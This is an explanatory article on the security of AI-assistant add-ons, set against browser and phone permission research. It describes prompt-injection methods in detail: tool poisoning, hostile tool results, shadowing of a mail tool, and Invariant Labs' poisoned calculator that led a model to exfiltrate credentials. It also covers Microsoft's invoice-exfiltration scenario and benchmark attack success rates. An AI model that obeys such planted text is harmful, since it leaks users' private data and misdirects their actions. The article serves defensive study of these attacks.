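# Third-party apps, plugins and tool servers as a weak point in hardened AI assistants

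## Hardened assistants and the add-ons attached to them

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers requests and acts through tools, which are functions such as sending an email, reading a file or searching a calendar. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the best known. By itself, an assistant has only the tools its provider included. Users extend it with add-ons: apps, plugins, skills, connectors and tool servers, many of which come from other companies or individual programmers.

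Browsers and phones developed in the same way. A browser maker can spend years on security, and a user can then install an extension from an unknown developer that reads every page. Assistants add a complication because a language model takes in both instructions and information through a single channel, as text. An add-on can therefore do damage through ordinary sentences as well as through its code.

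### What providers do to harden an assistant

Platform-level hardening means the protections that a provider builds into the model and the product around it. Much of it aims to prevent prompt injection, in which the model treats third-party text as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, gives the example of an assistant asked to summarise an email containing hidden text that tells the assistant to send out recent internal messages.

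Training is the innermost layer of defense. Providers train a model to give priority to the provider's own rules, then to those of the developer who built the product, then to the user's requests. Text from tools ranks last, and the model should treat it only as information. But this ranking is only a learned tendency. The model has no strict partition between instructions and data, like the one a database can keep between a query and the values it handles, so it can still follow a well-chosen sentence in a tool's output as an instruction.

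Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise one kind of content, add protection outside the model. In many of its products, Anthropic runs classifiers it calls probes, which inspect the results that tools return and flag anything resembling a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Some products add an "auto mode", which pairs the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls before they run, so an attack has to get past both.

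The remaining protections limit the harm when the model follows the wrong text. Code that the model writes runs in a sandbox, which restricts the files, network addresses and programs the code can reach. Link checks examine a web address before the assistant opens it, because the address itself can carry private data to the site's owner. Confirmation prompts require a person to approve consequential steps. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI requires one for any app action that sends data out of ChatGPT or changes an outside system. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode also restricts the features through which data could leave.

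### How well the hardening works

The Opus 5 card, from July 2026, has some of the fullest recent figures, most of which come from two kinds of test. The first is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Anthropic built with the security company Gray Swan, the British and American government AI testing institutes and other developers. People attacked leading models in 28 scenarios, trying to make them leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. The benchmark keeps 1,130 of those attacks, chosen because they also worked well on other models. The second uses Shade, a Gray Swan attack system that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. It gets 200 attempts at each scenario.

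| Test (models using extended thinking) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, chance of success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Coding, Shade, no added safeguards | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, Shade, with probes | 2.09% of attempts, 15 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use, Shade, no added safeguards | 7.14% of attempts, 7 of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
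| Computer use, Shade, with probes | 5.11% of attempts, 8 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |

The improvement from one model to the next is large, but it looks less complete when measured by scenario instead of by attempt. In the coding test, about one attempt in 180 worked, yet a persistent attacker got through at least once in a third of the scenarios. For browsing, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 test environments. The same article notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

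Two later cards continue the trend. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test, but Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

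OpenAI reported its own figures for GPT-5.6, the family before GPT-6, in an August update. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the largest variant, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files or tool responses succeeded far more often, at rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

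On the benchmark, Anthropic measured 20.0% for Sol within 15 attempts, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, which reverses the order of those three numbers. The two companies used different attacks and counted differently, so neither result refutes the other, but a buyer who relied on either table alone could rank the models in the wrong order.

Rates also depend on how good the attacker is. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a constrained coding environment, while on a graphical desktop the attacker had a 78.6% chance of succeeding by the 200th attempt. By July, 7% of coding attacks on the later Opus 4.8 were succeeding, most likely because the test was harder, not because the model was worse. Even the July coding figure may understate how vulnerable Opus 5 is, since Shade used methods developed on earlier models, and Anthropic had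 not yet opened the bounty programme in which people attack the new model directly.

Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive, arguing that real attackers do not know the target's set-up and risk detection with each attempt. This argument applies well to someone who plants text on a web page, but less well to an add-on developer, who can install the same assistant, test the add-on privately for as long as necessary, and publish it only once it works.

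### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and put the due date in the calendar. The assistant has mail and calendar add-ons, both attached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that lets assistants find and call external tools. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that follows.

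Before the user types anything, the assistant connects to each tool server, the program that offers the tools, and receives the name and a plain-language description of every tool. These go into the context, which is all the text the model reads when it decides what to do next, whoever wrote it. The context therefore contains third-party text before the user's request arrives, even if the request has nothing to do with those tools.

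The model compares the request with the tool descriptions and picks the tool that searches mail. It writes a call containing the tool's name and the search terms, and the assistant's software passes the call to the server, which executes it. The server's third-party code does whatever its author programmed, on whichever machine hosts the server, and the model receives only what the server returns.

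The server returns text, which is also added to the model's context. Third parties can shape this text in two ways, because the server composes it and it may contain emails from anyone who knows the user's address. The model finds the date in the text and then calls the calendar tool. Kumar and colleagues point out that the developer of a conventional program fixes the sequence of calls in advance, whereas here the model chooses the sequence as it goes. A sentence in the invoice can therefore influence what the assistant requests from the calendar tool.

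If the user has also installed a skill for handling invoices, its written instructions enter the context as guidance for the model to follow. An attack can therefore arrive through descriptions, results, instructions or code. Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, and its probes inspect those results. The low rates in its tests are good evidence about attacks through tool results, but much weaker evidence about hostile descriptions or skills.

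The user does not always start the cycle. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run automatically when a connected app receives a new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel or activity on a GitHub pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. The sender, who may be a stranger, then determines when the task runs and supplies the first piece of outside text.

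### Apps, connectors, plugins, skills and tool servers

The names for these add-ons overlap, and OpenAI has changed its usage more than once. Its current definitions, in *Plugins in ChatGPT* and *Plugin architecture*, fit the wider field reasonably well.

| Add-on | What it is | Where it runs | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | A link between the assistant and a service such as Slack or Google Drive, sometimes with its own buttons and views | Usually on its developer's servers; some apps run on the user's computer | The company behind the service, or another developer |
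| Connector | An earlier ChatGPT name for an app that draws on a user's accounts or other outside sources | As for an app | The assistant's provider or an outside developer |
| Skill | A folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular task | The text goes into the context; the scripts run wherever the assistant executes code | Anyone, including the user |
| Tool server | A program that offers tools, usually over MCP | On its developer's infrastructure or on the user's machine | Companies and individual programmers, often as open source |
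| Plugin | A package of skills, apps or both | Wherever its parts run | OpenAI, outside developers or a colleague |

A plugin can also contain what OpenAI calls a lifecycle hook, a command that runs at set points while ChatGPT's Work mode or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is working. Unlike a tool, a hook runs without the model choosing it. Installing a plugin on the web does not install its hook scripts, which must be available where the work is done.

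The distinction between app and plugin also matters for permissions. Installing a plugin does not by itself give access to the user's mailbox, because each app inside it still needs its own authorisation. OpenAI states that a plugin cannot reach content beyond what the app's connection allows. Once a plugin is installed and its apps are authorised, however, ChatGPT uses it automatically whenever it seems relevant, even if the user does not name it.

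### From the 2023 plugins to the 2026 directory

OpenAI first opened ChatGPT to outside services in March 2023 through "plugins". A developer supplied a description of a web service, and the model determined when to call it. In early 2024, OpenAI launched the GPT Store, a catalogue of custom versions of ChatGPT that users had built from their own instructions and files. OpenAI retired the original plugins that spring.

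Before Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, a developer who wanted to reach several assistants had to write a separate integration for each. With MCP, one server could work with any assistant that supported the standard. In little over a year, according to Kumar and colleagues, public registries and community lists listed thousands of repositories of server code. Many of these servers never pass through a provider's store.

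OpenAI adopted the rival's standard for its own apps, which it launched in October 2025 with seven chosen partners, including Spotify, Expedia and Zillow. On 17 December 2025, it invited submissions from developers generally, subject to its review, and opened an app directory inside ChatGPT (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Tech Now's *ChatGPT App Directory* reports that the older connectors also became apps around the same time. VentureBeat put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million users.

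On 9 July 2026, OpenAI moved the app directory into a directory of plugins, according to Composio's *10 Best ChatGPT Plugins I'm Using in 2026* (2026). Alpic reports that existing apps moved across without a new submission. In 2023, "plugin" meant a connection to a service, but it now means a bundle that may contain skills, and some plugins contain only skills. OpenAI is also phasing out custom GPTs. It stopped the creation of new ones in affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October 2026, and it lets some customers convert a GPT's instructions and files into a plugin.

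### Four protections an add-on can undo

An assistant comes from its provider with four protections that an add-on can remove: limited authority, separation of instructions from data, screened code and a known author. One can analyze any attack by asking which of these protections was missing, and any remedy by asking which it restores.

Limited authority is the simplest protection. An assistant with no connections can disclose little beyond what the user has typed or uploaded. Once someone attaches a mail account and a payment service, the same mistake can do far more harm. Anthropic singles out the combination of access to private data and the power to act as especially dangerous. Users also lose track of the authority they have granted. Composio, which connects assistants to other software, describes people who attach eleven plugins in an evening, then a week later use only one and have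 forgotten the permissions they gave the other ten.

The ranking of sources is meant to separate instructions from data, but add-ons pose a problem that better training cannot simply remove. The model is supposed to treat an email as untrusted, whereas it is supposed to follow a skill and has to rely on a tool's description to determine when the tool applies. An attacker can abuse that reliance through tool poisoning, which places a hostile instruction in the description itself.

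An add-on's code can do damage without involving the model. A provider can test its own tools and confine code the model writes to a sandbox, but a tool server on the user's machine is an ordinary program outside that sandbox. Kumar and colleagues note that it runs with the privileges of its host process and may be able to reach local files, passwords and other secrets, the network, and any service for which it holds credentials.

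Someone who uses an assistant without add-ons deals with one company, which has a reputation and a support desk. Each add-on brings in another party, and if that party runs a remote server, it can change how the server behaves without changing anything on the user's side. OpenAI gives some plugins in ChatGPT's directory an "OpenAI Verified" badge after reviewing them for quality, reliability and usefulness, but it advises organisations that the badge does not replace their own privacy, security or vendor review.

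## What an add-on is allowed to do

Permissions are usually the first limit on third-party code. Each one allows a specific action, such as reading the user's contacts, and the system refuses any action that hasn't been granted. The underlying principle is least privilege: a component should have only the authority its job requires, to limit the harm a mistake in it can cause.

A permission list also works as a warning, because the user can read it and decline. Browsers and phones have used permissions both to limit damage and to warn users for more than fifteen years. Research offers fairly encouraging evidence that permissions contain damage, but much less that they help people choose.

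### Chrome's extension design

Firefox extensions once ran with the user's full privileges, so they could read and write any file and start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular extensions and found that 88% needed less than full privileges. Most also relied on unnecessarily powerful browser functions, which made their privileges hard to cut back. The paper proposed a stricter system, which Google adopted for Chrome.

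Many browser extensions had more access than they needed. An extension that hides advertisements on a page, for example, doesn't need to open the user's documents. *Content scripts in chromium* (Boodman, 2009) reports that about 75% of that week's top 20 Firefox extensions mainly changed web pages rather than the browser itself.

Chrome's extension system, which Google introduced in 2009, had three parts. The first, privilege separation, split each extension into content scripts and a core. The content scripts read and altered web pages, where hostile material was most likely to appear, and had almost no authority. The core held the authority and communicated with the content scripts by message. A second part, isolated worlds, kept a content script's functions and variables apart from the page's own code, even while both worked on the same page. The third was a permissions list. Each developer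 had to declare, in a file packaged with the extension, which browser features and websites the extension would use. An attacker who took over the extension could not add to that list.

In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner tested how well this worked by examining the 50 most popular extensions in Google's directory in June 2011 and 50 chosen at random. They watched the extensions' network traffic, read their source code and built attacks to confirm each flaw. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions. The popular extensions were not safer, since 22 of them had a flaw, compared with 18 of the random ones.

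The worst flaws were in the core, and 27 extensions had at least one. Without permissions, each of the 27 would have given an attacker everything the browser could do. With permissions, the outcomes looked like this:

| What an attacker could reach through the extension's worst core flaw | Share of the 27 extensions |
|---|---|
| The content of every website | 44% |
| Private data such as browsing history, or particular sensitive sites | 30% |
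| Sites or functions of little sensitivity | 11% |
| Nothing that needed a permission | 15% |

Carlini and colleagues concluded that permissions significantly reduced the severity of half the core flaws. They recommended permissions as a second line of defense and warned against relying on them alone. That seems right, given that 12 of the 27 extensions still exposed every site the user visited.

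Isolated worlds did even better, as only three extensions had a flaw in a content script. Privilege separation helped less because most flaws in the core could be exploited without going through a content script. Of the 50 core flaws, 44 came from scripts or data that the extension fetched over unencrypted connections and passed straight to the core. Developers also weakened the separation. The researchers examined 61 extensions with sound content scripts to see what an attacker could do if one of those scripts were compromised. In 38% of them, the script could get the core to use some of the core's privileges on its behalf.

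Thirty-one extensions had a flaw that their developers could have avoided by following two simple practices, one of which was using an encrypted connection where one was available. Carlini and colleagues therefore argued for rules that the browser enforces. Two bans on unsafe ways of loading scripts would have prevented 47 of the 50 core flaws, although one of the bans would have broken 79% of the extensions until their developers rewrote parts of the code. Starting with Chrome 18, Google required a policy of this kind for extensions that used the browser's newer features.

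All of this concerns honest developers. Chrome's designers had set out to protect users from "benign-but-buggy" extensions, and Carlini and colleagues left malicious ones out of their study because stopping those takes different tactics, such as warnings, scans of the store and user ratings. An attacker who hijacks an honest extension is limited to the permissions its developer requested for a legitimate purpose, but a dishonest developer chooses which permissions to request. Such a developer can ask for access to every website, offer a plausible reason, and copy what the user reads without exceeding those permissions. The only remaining safeguard is a person who reads the request and refuses it.

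### Whether people read the list

Android used permission prompts on a very large scale. In 2011 Google did not review Android apps before listing them and relied on permissions to alert users to invasive ones. Just before installation, the phone showed every permission the app requested, from a set of 134, and the user could accept them all or cancel.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 more. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions during an installation. The laboratory figure is more persuasive because the researchers watched people install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could classify, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew it existed but skipped it, and ten had never noticed it.

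Understanding was even poorer. Only eight of 302 respondents correctly answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of all answers included at least one correct option. But the errors still mattered. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let an app place calls.

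A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permission warnings had made them cancel an installation. Nearly all of them read user reviews, and Felt and colleagues suggested that the few who paid attention to permissions could protect everyone else by complaining there. That could work for an app with a million users, but it offers little protection to the first few hundred people who install an obscure tool server.

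Phone makers then switched to asking for permission at the moment of use, Apple in 2012 and Google in 2015 with Android 6.0. A request for camera access makes more sense to someone who has just pressed the camera button, and the user can refuse it and keep the app.

People still accepted most requests. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 Americans on their own phones for six weeks and found that participants granted 84% of requests. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries for 30 days and found almost the same result, with a refusal rate of 16.7%. Google employed some of the researchers on each study.

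People can accept most permission requests without being careless, since most apps are harmless and people want them to work. In the study by Cao and colleagues, participants refused 26.9% of the requests they had not expected and 12.2% of those they had. Their most common reason for agreeing was that they wanted a feature that needed the permission. One of the most common reasons for refusing was that the app should not need it, which is the principle of least privilege.

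However, users' judgment depended on information that came mostly from the developer. When a request came with an explanation, the refusal rate fell from 15.4% to 7.1%, which gives a dishonest developer a reason to write a reassuring one. Cao and colleagues recorded whether an explanation appeared but could not easily judge its quality. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which many apps requested more access than their explanations mentioned.

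When Shen and colleagues showed people Android's standard permission dialogs, only 6.1% could work out everything the permissions covered. For example, letting an app "make and manage phone calls" also gave it the phone's unique identifier. On Android 6 to 9, apps built for versions before Android 6 still received all their permissions at installation. Of 4,636 users whose settings the researchers collected, 61.8% had at least one such app. These users had installed a tool for checking permissions, so they were probably more careful than most.

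Even a well-understood approval can cover more than the person meant. The phone shows a prompt when an app first tries to use the microphone, and the answer also applies to later uses. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* found, in an experiment with a mock app, that seeing a resource used after a button press did not lead people to expect its use in the background later. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, 2015), at least 80% of participants would have blocked at least one request that their apps had actually made, and participants considered over a third of the requests invasive.

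Bonné and colleagues found something similar when they asked participants about their permissions twice. Right after granting a permission, participants were comfortable with their choice 90% of the time. At the end of the six weeks, the researchers asked how they would feel about a particular app having access to particular data, without mentioning that it already did. In 29% of cases, participants were not at all comfortable.

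### How an assistant hands over authority

Assistants mostly use OAuth, the web's system for sharing access to accounts. When a user connects a mailbox, the mail service shows its own sign-in page and lists the scopes, or kinds of access, that the assistant or add-on is requesting. If the user agrees, the service issues a token, a string of characters that stands in for the password and works only within those scopes.

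OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that ChatGPT never receives the user's password and that the platform keeps tokens out of the model's context, so a planted instruction has little chance of extracting one. But an attacker may not need the token, because the platform attaches it when the model calls a tool, such as the one that sends mail.

OpenAI also says that an app can reach only data the user is already allowed to view. In a company, that stops an employee from using ChatGPT to open the chief executive's files. It does not limit the app to the data a task requires, and someone who has kept the same mailbox for ten years can view a lot of email.

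The rules for tool servers are meant to keep access narrower. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification says a server should tell the assistant's software which scopes a resource needs. The protocol's documentation also says the software should request only the scopes necessary for the intended operations. Both are recommendations, and a server can still work if neither is followed.

Scopes also tend to accumulate. If a task needs more access than the user first granted, the software can request more, a procedure called step-up authorisation. The specification recommends that the new request include the scopes already granted, so that other operations do not stop working. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, justifies this on the grounds that a task can span several systems, run for a long time and need further privileges as new information arrives. This is reasonable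 for a single task, but over a year a connection that began with permission to read one folder can accumulate every permission that any task has required.

In ChatGPT, company administrators can enable an app's read actions and write actions separately. When they choose all read actions, ChatGPT also selects a setting that enables any read actions the developer adds later. Unless administrators change that setting, they approve future read actions before they can review them.

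A tool server on the user's own machine, which runs outside the assistant's sandbox, may not show a consent screen. Descope's *MCP Server Security Best Practices*, a guide from a company that sells identity products, says that its OAuth advice is for remote servers and that local ones take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a computer passes to a program when it starts. That process doesn't give the user a list of scopes to approve.

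Chrome had a comparable exception. About 1.4% of extensions in the period Carlini and colleagues studied included a native program, which none of Chrome's three mechanisms could restrain. Google required a manual security review before accepting these extensions into its store. Someone who copies a tool server from a public list of repositories gets a program with similar access, often without any review.

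Skills are harder to classify because they formally have no authority. OpenAI's whitepaper says that a skill does not authorise access to outside systems unless something else, such as an app, a tool server or a script, supplies that access. If the user has connected several apps, the assistant already has it. When a skill's instructions say to collect a customer's recent contracts, for example, the assistant can use the file-storage connection that the user approved months earlier for another purpose. The skill works through a session that is already open, so the user sees no new consent screen.

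OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's controls on custom tool servers do not directly govern Codex when developers run it from a command line or a code editor. A company that blocks a server in ChatGPT therefore has to block it separately in Codex.

### An email add-on, worked through

Suppose a user installs an add-on to find suppliers' invoices and answer routine questions about them. The developer is honest and runs the add-on on a remote server. The user signs in to the mail service and approves two scopes, one for reading mail and one for sending it. Later, the user adds a skill for handling invoices.

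| What the user approved | What the user had in mind | What the component can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | Finding invoices | Every message in the mailbox, including private letters and password-reset links |
| Sending mail | Short replies to suppliers | Any address, with any text or attachment |
| A lasting connection | Not signing in each morning | The mailbox at any hour, until the token expires or someone revokes it |
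| A skill for invoices | Tidier replies | The mail connection and every other app authorised in the assistant |
| The same add-on as a local server, had the user chosen that version | Running a small program | The mailbox, the user's files, credentials on the machine and the network |

Now suppose a stranger sends the user an email containing an instruction to forward last quarter's invoices to an outside address. The model reads the email while looking for something else and, this time, complies. It calls the sending tool, and the add-on passes the request to the mail service, which checks the token and the scope. Both are valid, so the message goes out without any component exceeding its permissions.

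Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them. Permissions are a poor defense here because they control whether a program may send mail, not whose request the program is carrying out. The problem long predates language models. Carlini and colleagues found that Google's Voice extension, which let people place calls by clicking phone numbers on web pages, could not distinguish a user's click from one simulated by a hostile page. The extension asked for confirmation, but its dialog appeared inside the page, so the page could simulate that click too.

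Chrome's designers tried to separate the code that read untrusted web pages from the code that had authority to act. A typical AI assistant lacks this division because the same model reads a stranger's email and chooses which tool to use next. Some designs restore the division by using separate execution environments.

An organisation can also narrow an add-on's authority. OpenAI lets Enterprise administrators set parameter constraints, which are rules about the values a tool will accept. An administrator could allow the sending tool to write only to addresses at the company's own domain, or let the model search only messages from approved senders. Software enforces these rules, so persuading the model does not change them. In the example, the domain rule would block the forwarded invoices. It would also block legitimate replies to suppliers unless the administrator approved their domains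 too. Someone using the assistant at home may have no administrator to set such rules.

The developer can create a different kind of confused deputy when setting up the connection. Some tool servers link many assistants to one mail service and identify themselves to it the same way every time. Once the user has approved such a server, the mail service may store the approval and skip its consent screen on the next request. An attacker who registers with the same server can exploit this. If the user follows the attacker's link, the mail service treats the request as already approved, and the attacker gains access to the mailbox.

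The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires such an intermediary to obtain consent separately for each program that connects through it. The consent page must name the program, list the scopes and show where the authorisation will go, and the user must see it before the intermediary contacts the mail service. To the user, this looks like a redundant screen, which may tempt developers to leave it out.

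Token passthrough is another shortcut, in which a developer saves work by having the server accept any token and forward it unchanged. Each token has an intended recipient, called its audience in OAuth. In the example, the assistant should send the add-on's server a token issued for that server, and the server should use a different token with the mail service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* forbids passthrough and requires a server to reject tokens not issued for it.

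The harm is easy to miss because everything appears to work. The server can no longer reliably identify which program is calling, so any limits it places on particular callers stop working. The mail service's logs may show the wrong source for requests, which makes an investigation harder. Someone who has stolen a token from another service can try it on this server and use the server to extract data. The user approved the same two scopes either way and cannot tell from the consent screen which kind of server is behind it.

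### The case for broad permissions

Developers sometimes have a good reason to request wide access. The Firefox extensions that Barth and colleagues examined had fixed functions, so a researcher could compare what each one did with what it was able to do. But an assistant works out its steps as it goes. A request to prepare for a meeting might involve the calendar, old messages, a shared document and a customer database, and nobody knows which until the model has started. Under narrow permissions, the task would stop at each of these and wait for a person, and many users would decide that the assistant was not worth having.

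People who see too many permission prompts may stop reading them, a problem usually called prompt fatigue or warning fatigue. Felt and colleagues saw hints of this in the laboratory, where three of the ten participants who knew about the permission list but ignored it said they used to read it. Another participant gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many did. About 90% of Android apps showed a permission warning at the time, so the warning did little to distinguish one app from another. Three people are weak evidence, and Felt and colleagues offered fatigue only as a possible explanation.

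The later studies suggest that timely requests hold people's attention better. Cao and colleagues let participants say that they had answered just to make the screen go away, but participants chose this less often than reasons to do with the app's features. Refusal rates were about the same as Bonné and colleagues had found three years earlier, although comparing two different groups of people cannot show whether any individual grew tired of the requests.

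But those phone users made only about 21 permission decisions each in 30 days, calculated from the figures in Cao and colleagues. An assistant that confirms every message, file change and calendar entry could ask for that many in an afternoon. The relatively good results from phones come from people who were interrupted far less often, and people may not weigh the twentieth request of the day as carefully as the first.

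OpenAI's whitepaper describes a range of options for administrators: confirmation before every read and write, before writes only, before important or sensitive actions only, or broader use subject to OpenAI's other protections. Each successive option interrupts the user less and leaves more of the decision to the model and the classifiers around it. The whitepaper gives no figures on how often people reject a request or approve one they should have stopped.

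Researchers have looked for ways for phones to ask users for permission less often without granting apps everything. Bonné and colleagues describe a proposal to skip the prompt when access follows directly from something the user did, and to require explicit approval for access in the background. A user who types "send this to Anna" to an assistant has already given permission in the ordinary sense, but has not approved a task that starts because a stranger's email arrived. The rule is harder to apply to an assistant than to a phone button that does one thing, because the model interprets the user's sentence and may add steps of its own.

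Another approach is to predict how the user would answer. Bonné and colleagues report that Wijesekera's later work used a classifier that considered the circumstances of each request. In a study of 131 people, it matched their preferences far more accurately than asking once and reusing the answer. Anthropic's auto mode similarly asks the user fewer questions but makes them more dependent on a classifier.

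## How an add-on's text can steer the assistant

An add-on can influence the model's decision to call a tool with ordinary sentences, because the model reads the add-on's descriptions and results in the same context as the user's request. Permissions limit what the tool can do once called, but they don't determine why the model calls it. Unless the assistant's design keeps instructions separate from data, someone who can write part of the add-on's text may be able to redirect the assistant without finding a flaw in anyone's code.

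### Poisoned descriptions, hostile results and shadowed tools

Tool poisoning can use a tool's name, its description or its schema, which is the list of inputs the tool accepts. The add-on's developer writes all of this text, so the attack requires a developer who is dishonest or has lost control of the add-on. The model may act on the text without calling the tool. Users often see only a short summary of the text.

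A legitimate tool can return hostile text, as it did with the stranger's email in the invoice example. The attacker doesn't have to publish an add-on or persuade anyone to install it, but the assistant has to fetch the message or page that contains the text.

One tool's text can also change how the model uses another tool, which security researchers call shadowing. Suppose the description of a currency converter contains a rule about outgoing email. When the user later asks the assistant to email a colleague, the model follows that rule and gives the trusted mail tool the wrong address. The converter never runs, so a log of tool calls shows only the mail tool.

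A model that resists one of these attacks may still be vulnerable to another. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took hostile texts that an older benchmark had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. These texts worked 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8b, a small open model from Alibaba, while texts written specifically for descriptions worked 41.8% of the time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool result gets more attention than a tool description because it is the newest text in the context. A description is one entry among many, and nothing in particular prompts the model to obey a bare command there. Whether or not that explanation is right, testing an assistant against hostile results can't replace testing it against poisoned descriptions.

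### From the 2023 plugins to Microsoft's warning

The problem is older than MCP. For *LLM Platform Security* (2023), Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined 268 plugins from ChatGPT's first plugin store in June and July of that year. Each plugin had one description for users and another for the model. The researchers read the files containing these descriptions, looked for possible abuses, and installed suspicious plugins to see what ChatGPT did.

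The description of AMZPRO, a ChatGPT plugin for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the user's language, but with AMZPRO enabled, it answered in English for the rest of the session, even though the user never used the plugin.

The description of Expedia's plugin included an instruction to use it for any travel question. When the researchers also installed two competing travel plugins, ChatGPT sent their questions to Expedia without asking which service they preferred. Another plugin, Lexi Shopper, recommended Amazon products and mentioned Amazon in its description. ChatGPT sent it requests even from users who had asked not to use a third-party service.

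| What a plugin appeared able to do | Number of plugins |
|---|---|
| Claim all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Take requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take over the assistant's session | 6 |
| Influence what the assistant sends to another plugin | 2 |

The counts cover plugins that were capable of risky behaviour. Iqbal and colleagues did not accuse the developers of malice and stressed that bugs or vague interfaces could explain what they saw. OpenAI thanked them but decided the issues posed no security risk to the platform.

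An answer in the wrong language is only a nuisance, but it showed that an unused add-on could change a whole conversation. The Expedia case also suggests why descriptions are hard to review. Legitimate companies have a commercial reason to write in commands, because they want the model to choose their tool, so a reviewer can't treat every command as an attack.

The security company Invariant Labs named tool poisoning in its *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025. Its researchers built a calculator tool with a hidden instruction in the description and attached it to Cursor, a popular coding assistant. When a user asked for a sum, the model read private files, including login credentials, and passed their contents to the calculator as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its confirmation window left out most of what the call contained.

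In a second experiment, the researchers connected the calculator alongside a trusted mail tool. The calculator's description changed how the model addressed email, and every message went to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full descriptions, fixing the version of each tool, putting stricter boundaries between servers, and using its own security product. The experiments show that the attack was possible on one assistant at one time, but they did not measure how often it would succeed.

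In a more recent warning, published on 30 June 2026, Microsoft's incident-response team described an attack on a company's invoice assistant (Microsoft, 2026). TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* confirms the date.

In Microsoft's scenario, a finance team connects its assistant to Outlook, a list of approved suppliers and an outside service that checks bank details. The team approves the service without a separate security review. The service's developer later changes its tool description so that the model attaches a summary of unpaid invoices to the requests it sends there. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the analyst gets a normal answer and the attacker gets the summary. No single step breaks a rule, because the analyst was entitled to see the invoices and the company had approved the service.

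Microsoft reports observing these techniques in 2026 against a growing range of company assistants, but it names no affected organisation and gives no number of cases. The invoice story illustrates a pattern rather than a specific incident. Microsoft's unusually wide view of its customers' systems gives its statement some weight, but nobody outside the company can check it. Its main advice is to review a changed tool description as carefully as a changed system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model).

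### What two large benchmarks measured

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, MCPTox, from 45 real tool servers with 353 tools. They wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing a harmless request with a poisoned tool, and tried them on 20 model configurations. An attack succeeded if the model answered with a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the hostile instruction, whether or not the poisoned tool itself ran.

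The attacks' average success rate was 36.5%. The rate was highest against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and near the average against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 34.3%. The most effective attacks changed one detail of the user's request, such as the recipient of a message, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. The model still called the tool the user would expect in those cases, which may make the change harder to notice.

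Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction. In 18.9% of the failures, it called the poisoned tool directly. Wang and colleagues counted these cases as failures because the attack was no longer stealthy, but a user might reasonably count some of them as successes for the attacker.

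A year later, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested whether such attacks also worked when the assistant actually ran the tools. The study used 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, and connected each model to the tools in 12 ways. Eleven used a framework, a software library for building assistants, and the twelfth called the model directly. The full test had 9,720 combinations and ran from 22 to 24 July 2026.

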